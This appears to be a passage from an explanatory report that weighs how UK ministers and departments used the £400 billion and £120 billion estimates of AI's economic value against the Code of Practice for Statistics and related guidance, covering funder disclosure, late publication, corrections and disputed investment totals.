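Official data cannot yet confirm or rule out the £400 billion or the £120 billion estimate, so readers have to judge both largely by what ministers and officials disclosed about them. The UK's rules on such disclosure cover outside research as well as official statistics, but they do not explicitly require anyone to name the company that paid for the research.

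### The rules on using figures

The main rules are in the Code of Practice for Statistics. Its *Standards for the Public Use of Statistics, Data and Wider Analysis*, from the UK Statistics Authority, require public bodies to be clear about where a figure comes from and to explain its main limitations. They must publish the analysis behind a figure before or when they use it. They must not cherry-pick figures, take them out of context or place "undue certainty" on them.

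The authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, polices the Code. Its *Guidance on the Standards for the Public Use of Statistics* (2025) applies the Standards to press releases, speeches, interviews and policy documents, and includes research and economic modelling in "wider analysis". Both AI estimates therefore fall under the Standards. The duty on ministers is light, though, because the Ministerial Code only requires them to be "mindful" of the Code of Practice. The regulator investigates concerns and sometimes intervenes publicly, but it does not appear to have ruled on either AI figure.

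Some of these rules are newer than the £400 billion claim. The Office for Statistics Regulation began campaigning in 2021 for "intelligent transparency", its term for using figures openly and clearly, and first published its *Regulatory guidance on intelligent transparency* (2022) almost three years before Clifford's plan. The principles became part of the Code only with its third edition, in autumn 2025. On 19 November that year the authority's deputy chair, Penny Young, wrote to ministers about the new edition. Young (2025), in *Transparency and a refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics*, told them to quote only analysis that was already public and recommended that departments link directly to the source of every figure they use, which the regulator's *Intelligent transparency review 2025* (2025) calls "a key requirement".

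Government analysts have a separate guide to checking their work, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025). It supplements the *Government analysis functional standard* (2021), which covers the people who use analysis as well as those who produce it. Somebody independent of the analyst must check every piece of analysis, and the check must be more thorough when more depends on the analysis. Officials who reuse older work may need to confirm that its method and assumptions suit the new purpose. The guide also suggests setting a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis.

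The AQuA Book makes departments accountable for the quality of research they commission from outsiders. This rule does not cover the £400 billion estimate, because Google commissioned it. The book's advice on reusing older work is more relevant, at least to officials who quoted the figure after the current edition came out in June 2025.

### Whether anyone has to name the funder

Neither the Standards nor the AQuA Book has a rule on declaring who funded a piece of evidence. The closest requirements are to be clear about where a figure comes from and to give its key context. In its statement of compliance with the Code, DSIT promised to present data "free from political and commercial influences", but this covers the department's own statistics.

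Clifford's footnote named the consultancy that produced the estimate, which was enough if "where a figure comes from" is read narrowly. A broader reading includes who paid for the figure. This better fits the purpose of the Standards, which is to let the public understand the basis for a claim. Most readers would want to know that a company selling AI had paid for an estimate of AI's benefits, even if they still accepted the estimate. Narayan disclosed this briefly in his October 2026 answer, with the words "commissioned by Google and produced by Public First".

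### How the two estimates compare

| | £400 billion | £120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Source given | In the action plan's footnote, but not in Skills England's press release | In DSIT's explainer, but not in Narayan's answer |
| Funder stated | Not in government documents until October 2026 | No outside funder; DSIT did the calculation, using OECD research |
| Method published | In outline | In five equations, but late |
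| Uncertainty stated | Only by the word "could" or "up to" | By a range and the words "hugely uncertain" |
| Correction made | No | No, although DSIT promised updates |

The clearest breach is Skills England's headline about a "£400bn AI skills gap", which was wrong about what the £400 billion measured. The Office for Statistics Regulation advises officials to imagine which single sentence a journalist would quote (here, the headline) and to make sure it would not mislead on its own.

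Narayan told Spencer that the analysis behind the £400 billion was already public. The report is public, but the regulator also expects a one-off analysis that a department publishes to support an announcement to be detailed enough to support the claim. Departments need not release raw data. Public First's six bullet points would not meet this standard, because nobody can derive the £400 billion from them. The missing task ratings came from a language model. The Government Analysis Function treats such models as black boxes and advises analysts to rely more heavily on experts to check their output. Nothing published suggests that anyone in government asked to see the ratings before quoting the result.

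DSIT did much better, since readers can reproduce its £117 billion figure with simple arithmetic. But it published the method late. When somebody refers publicly to unpublished analysis, the regulator allows at most 72 hours to publish it. Lloyd gave the Lords the £55–140 billion range on 17 November 2025, and DSIT published its working 72 days later. Young's letter about quoting only public analysis went out two days after Lloyd's answer. In DSIT's defence, the OECD's growth rates had been public since June. Only the conversion into pounds was missing, but readers could not have worked that out themselves.

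DSIT also published the calculations in an explainer for a training programme, on the day the government promoted that programme. The Standards require public bodies to publish analysis separately from related policy statements, so that people can trust its impartiality. DSIT was responsible for getting firms to use AI and had a political interest in showing that this would pay off, although it had no commercial interest in a high estimate. The press release that day gave only the top of the range, £140 billion, which is the kind of selective use that the Standards forbid.

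An independent check might also have caught the double counting in DSIT's equations. The explainer does not mention one, although the AQuA Book does not require departments to publish such checks.

In his October answer, Narayan gave a better source for the older £400 billion figure than for the newer £120 billion one. He did not mention the explainer that sets out the £120 billion figure, and UK Parliament's record of the answer does not link to a source for either figure.

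### Correcting a figure that was never official

DSIT had a revisions policy for its official statistics. When a minor revision changed a figure, the department would mark it, explain the change and, where possible, state its size. If the method had changed, the department would describe how. The policy did not cover the £400 billion estimate, which was neither an official statistic nor DSIT's own work.

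Clifford had finished his plan, Skills England had quoted it, and DSIT had produced a different number, so nobody in government was clearly responsible for correcting the £400 billion figure. Young recommended that departments monitor how they use figures publicly and deal promptly with any misuse. A department that did this could have asked Skills England to amend its press release, or added a note below the two quotations valuing AI at over £400 billion in the January 2026 release.

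Narayan's answer was a partial correction, but it did not explain why the estimates differ. Narayan could have explained in one sentence that DSIT used a different method and assumed that only about a fifth of firms would use AI in their core business by 2030.

### The arguments over the government's conduct

The strongest objection is to how the £400 billion estimate gained authority. Google paid for an estimate that supported its requests to ministers. Clifford was then chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, as Kyle noted in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). His plan, and Skills England's use of it, gave the estimate official standing, apparently without any government economist having to vouch for it.

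Spencer, however, only asked for the evidence and did not accuse anyone of this. In reporting the answer, Stan did not accuse ministers of misleading anyone either.

The defence is strongest for Clifford's plan. He wrote that AI "could" add £400 billion and cited a report that disclosed its funder. DSIT had not yet published its own estimate, so he was not ignoring a lower official figure. His plan should have warned readers how uncertain the number was, but even Google left its proviso about "the right conditions" out of its *UK AI Opportunity Agenda*.

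The later uses are harder to defend. By the time Smith repeated the figure in 2026, DSIT's lower range was public, and even Public First had become more cautious. Smith could reasonably have argued that AI had improved so much since 2023 that the higher estimate was now more realistic, but he did not.

Public First has not published a lower UK estimate for 2030, and DSIT's figure is a separate calculation. This is therefore not quite a case of a forecast being revised, which would not make the original dishonest. There is no sign that anyone meant to deceive, but the Standards do not depend on intent, so a headline that takes a number out of context breaks them even if the official who wrote it believed it was accurate.

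### What depended on the £400 billion

No published spending decision or business case appears to be based on the figure. Clifford used it only to introduce his recommendations on AI adoption. The plan's most expensive proposals were about computing power, and he justified those separately. When a peer asked about a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, Vallance (2025) gave the plan's target of a twentyfold increase in computing capacity as the reason for committing £1 billion.

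A sound business case could not have used either estimate. Both cover everything AI might add to the economy, most of which would happen without any government programme. A minister deciding whether to spend £100 million on training needs to know how much the training itself would add. If it raised AI's total gain in 2030 by 0.1%, it would be worth £400 million that year on Public First's figure and £120 million on DSIT's. Someone would first have to estimate the 0.1%, and the choice of total could then make a weak programme look good.

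The £400 billion estimate may still have had influence. A large total makes AI look more urgent than planning reform or childcare, and helps a department compete for ministers' attention and money. This kind of influence does not appear in a business case, so the lack of a documented decision based on the estimate does not show that it had no effect.

### The £7.5 billion for AI Skills Boost

DSIT's estimate for AI Skills Boost covers a single policy. The programme aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030, up from an original target of 7.5 million, according to the *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026). The estimate of over £7.5 billion a year is based on a 1% rise in each trained worker's output, or about £770. The same calculation gives about £5.8 billion for the original target.

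The 1% is an assumption, which *AI Skills Boost* supports by citing IMF research in which British workers with AI skills earned about 7.5–8% more than others in the same occupation. Some of those workers would probably earn more even without them, and a short course may not teach the skills that employers pay extra for. Still, 1% is modest. It is equivalent to saving 17 hours in a 1,700-hour working year, while participants in Google's training scheme reported saving 122.

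The number of workers is more doubtful. By January 2026 the programme had recorded 1,001,147 completed courses, but a worker who takes three courses counts three times. The total covers courses from basic AI literacy to advanced machine learning, and includes those that the partner companies gave their own employees. Some of those companies would have trained their staff without a government programme. Even if a different worker had taken each course, and none would have taken it otherwise, the gain so far would be about £770 million a year.

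Outsiders cannot check how much these problems matter, because DSIT withheld the figures for each company and course as commercially sensitive. Google is one of the 11 partners. The explainer also omits the programme's cost, so readers cannot compare it with the benefit.

The £7.5 billion should not be added to the £120 billion either. When a trained bookkeeper persuades her firm to use AI for its accounts, the firm joins the rise in adoption already included in DSIT's £120 billion estimate.

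### The disputed investment totals

In March 2026 the Guardian challenged another set of official AI figures, reporting that the billions of pounds companies had promised to invest in British AI included "phantom investments". According to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), the newspaper argued that some of the money might not be real, that some of the data centres might not be new and that nobody could account for the jobs. The Guardian reported that one announced investment, of £1.9 billion, had no contract.

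As with the £400 billion, ministers had repeated figures from companies with an interest in the policy. On the day the action plan came out, Kyle told MPs that companies had committed £14 billion that week. Such a total can mix signed contracts with intentions, and new projects with ones that companies had already planned. Under the regulator's guidance, officials should consider how a figure is defined before they use it.

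Official data provide only a rough check. British businesses invested £11.2 billion in digital infrastructure in 2025, 4% less than the year before, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* (2026). Kyle had announced more than that for one week, but companies spread their commitments over several years and data centres take time to plan and build, so the figures do not conflict. The ONS figure also covers cables and software, and City AM reported that the ONS could not separate out data centres. The fall could therefore reflect broken promises or slow construction.

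The ONS handled a change in its own figures better than the government handled the £400 billion estimate. When its new measure of digital infrastructure came out roughly three times as large as the old one, the ONS explained that it had widened the definition to match other major economies.

Investment promises are also easier to check than either estimate of AI's economic impact. A reporter can ask for the contract or visit the site, and by 2030 it should be clear which data centres exist. Nobody can observe how large the British economy would have been without AI, so even after 2030 the main evidence for the £120 billion will be the published method and its stated limits.
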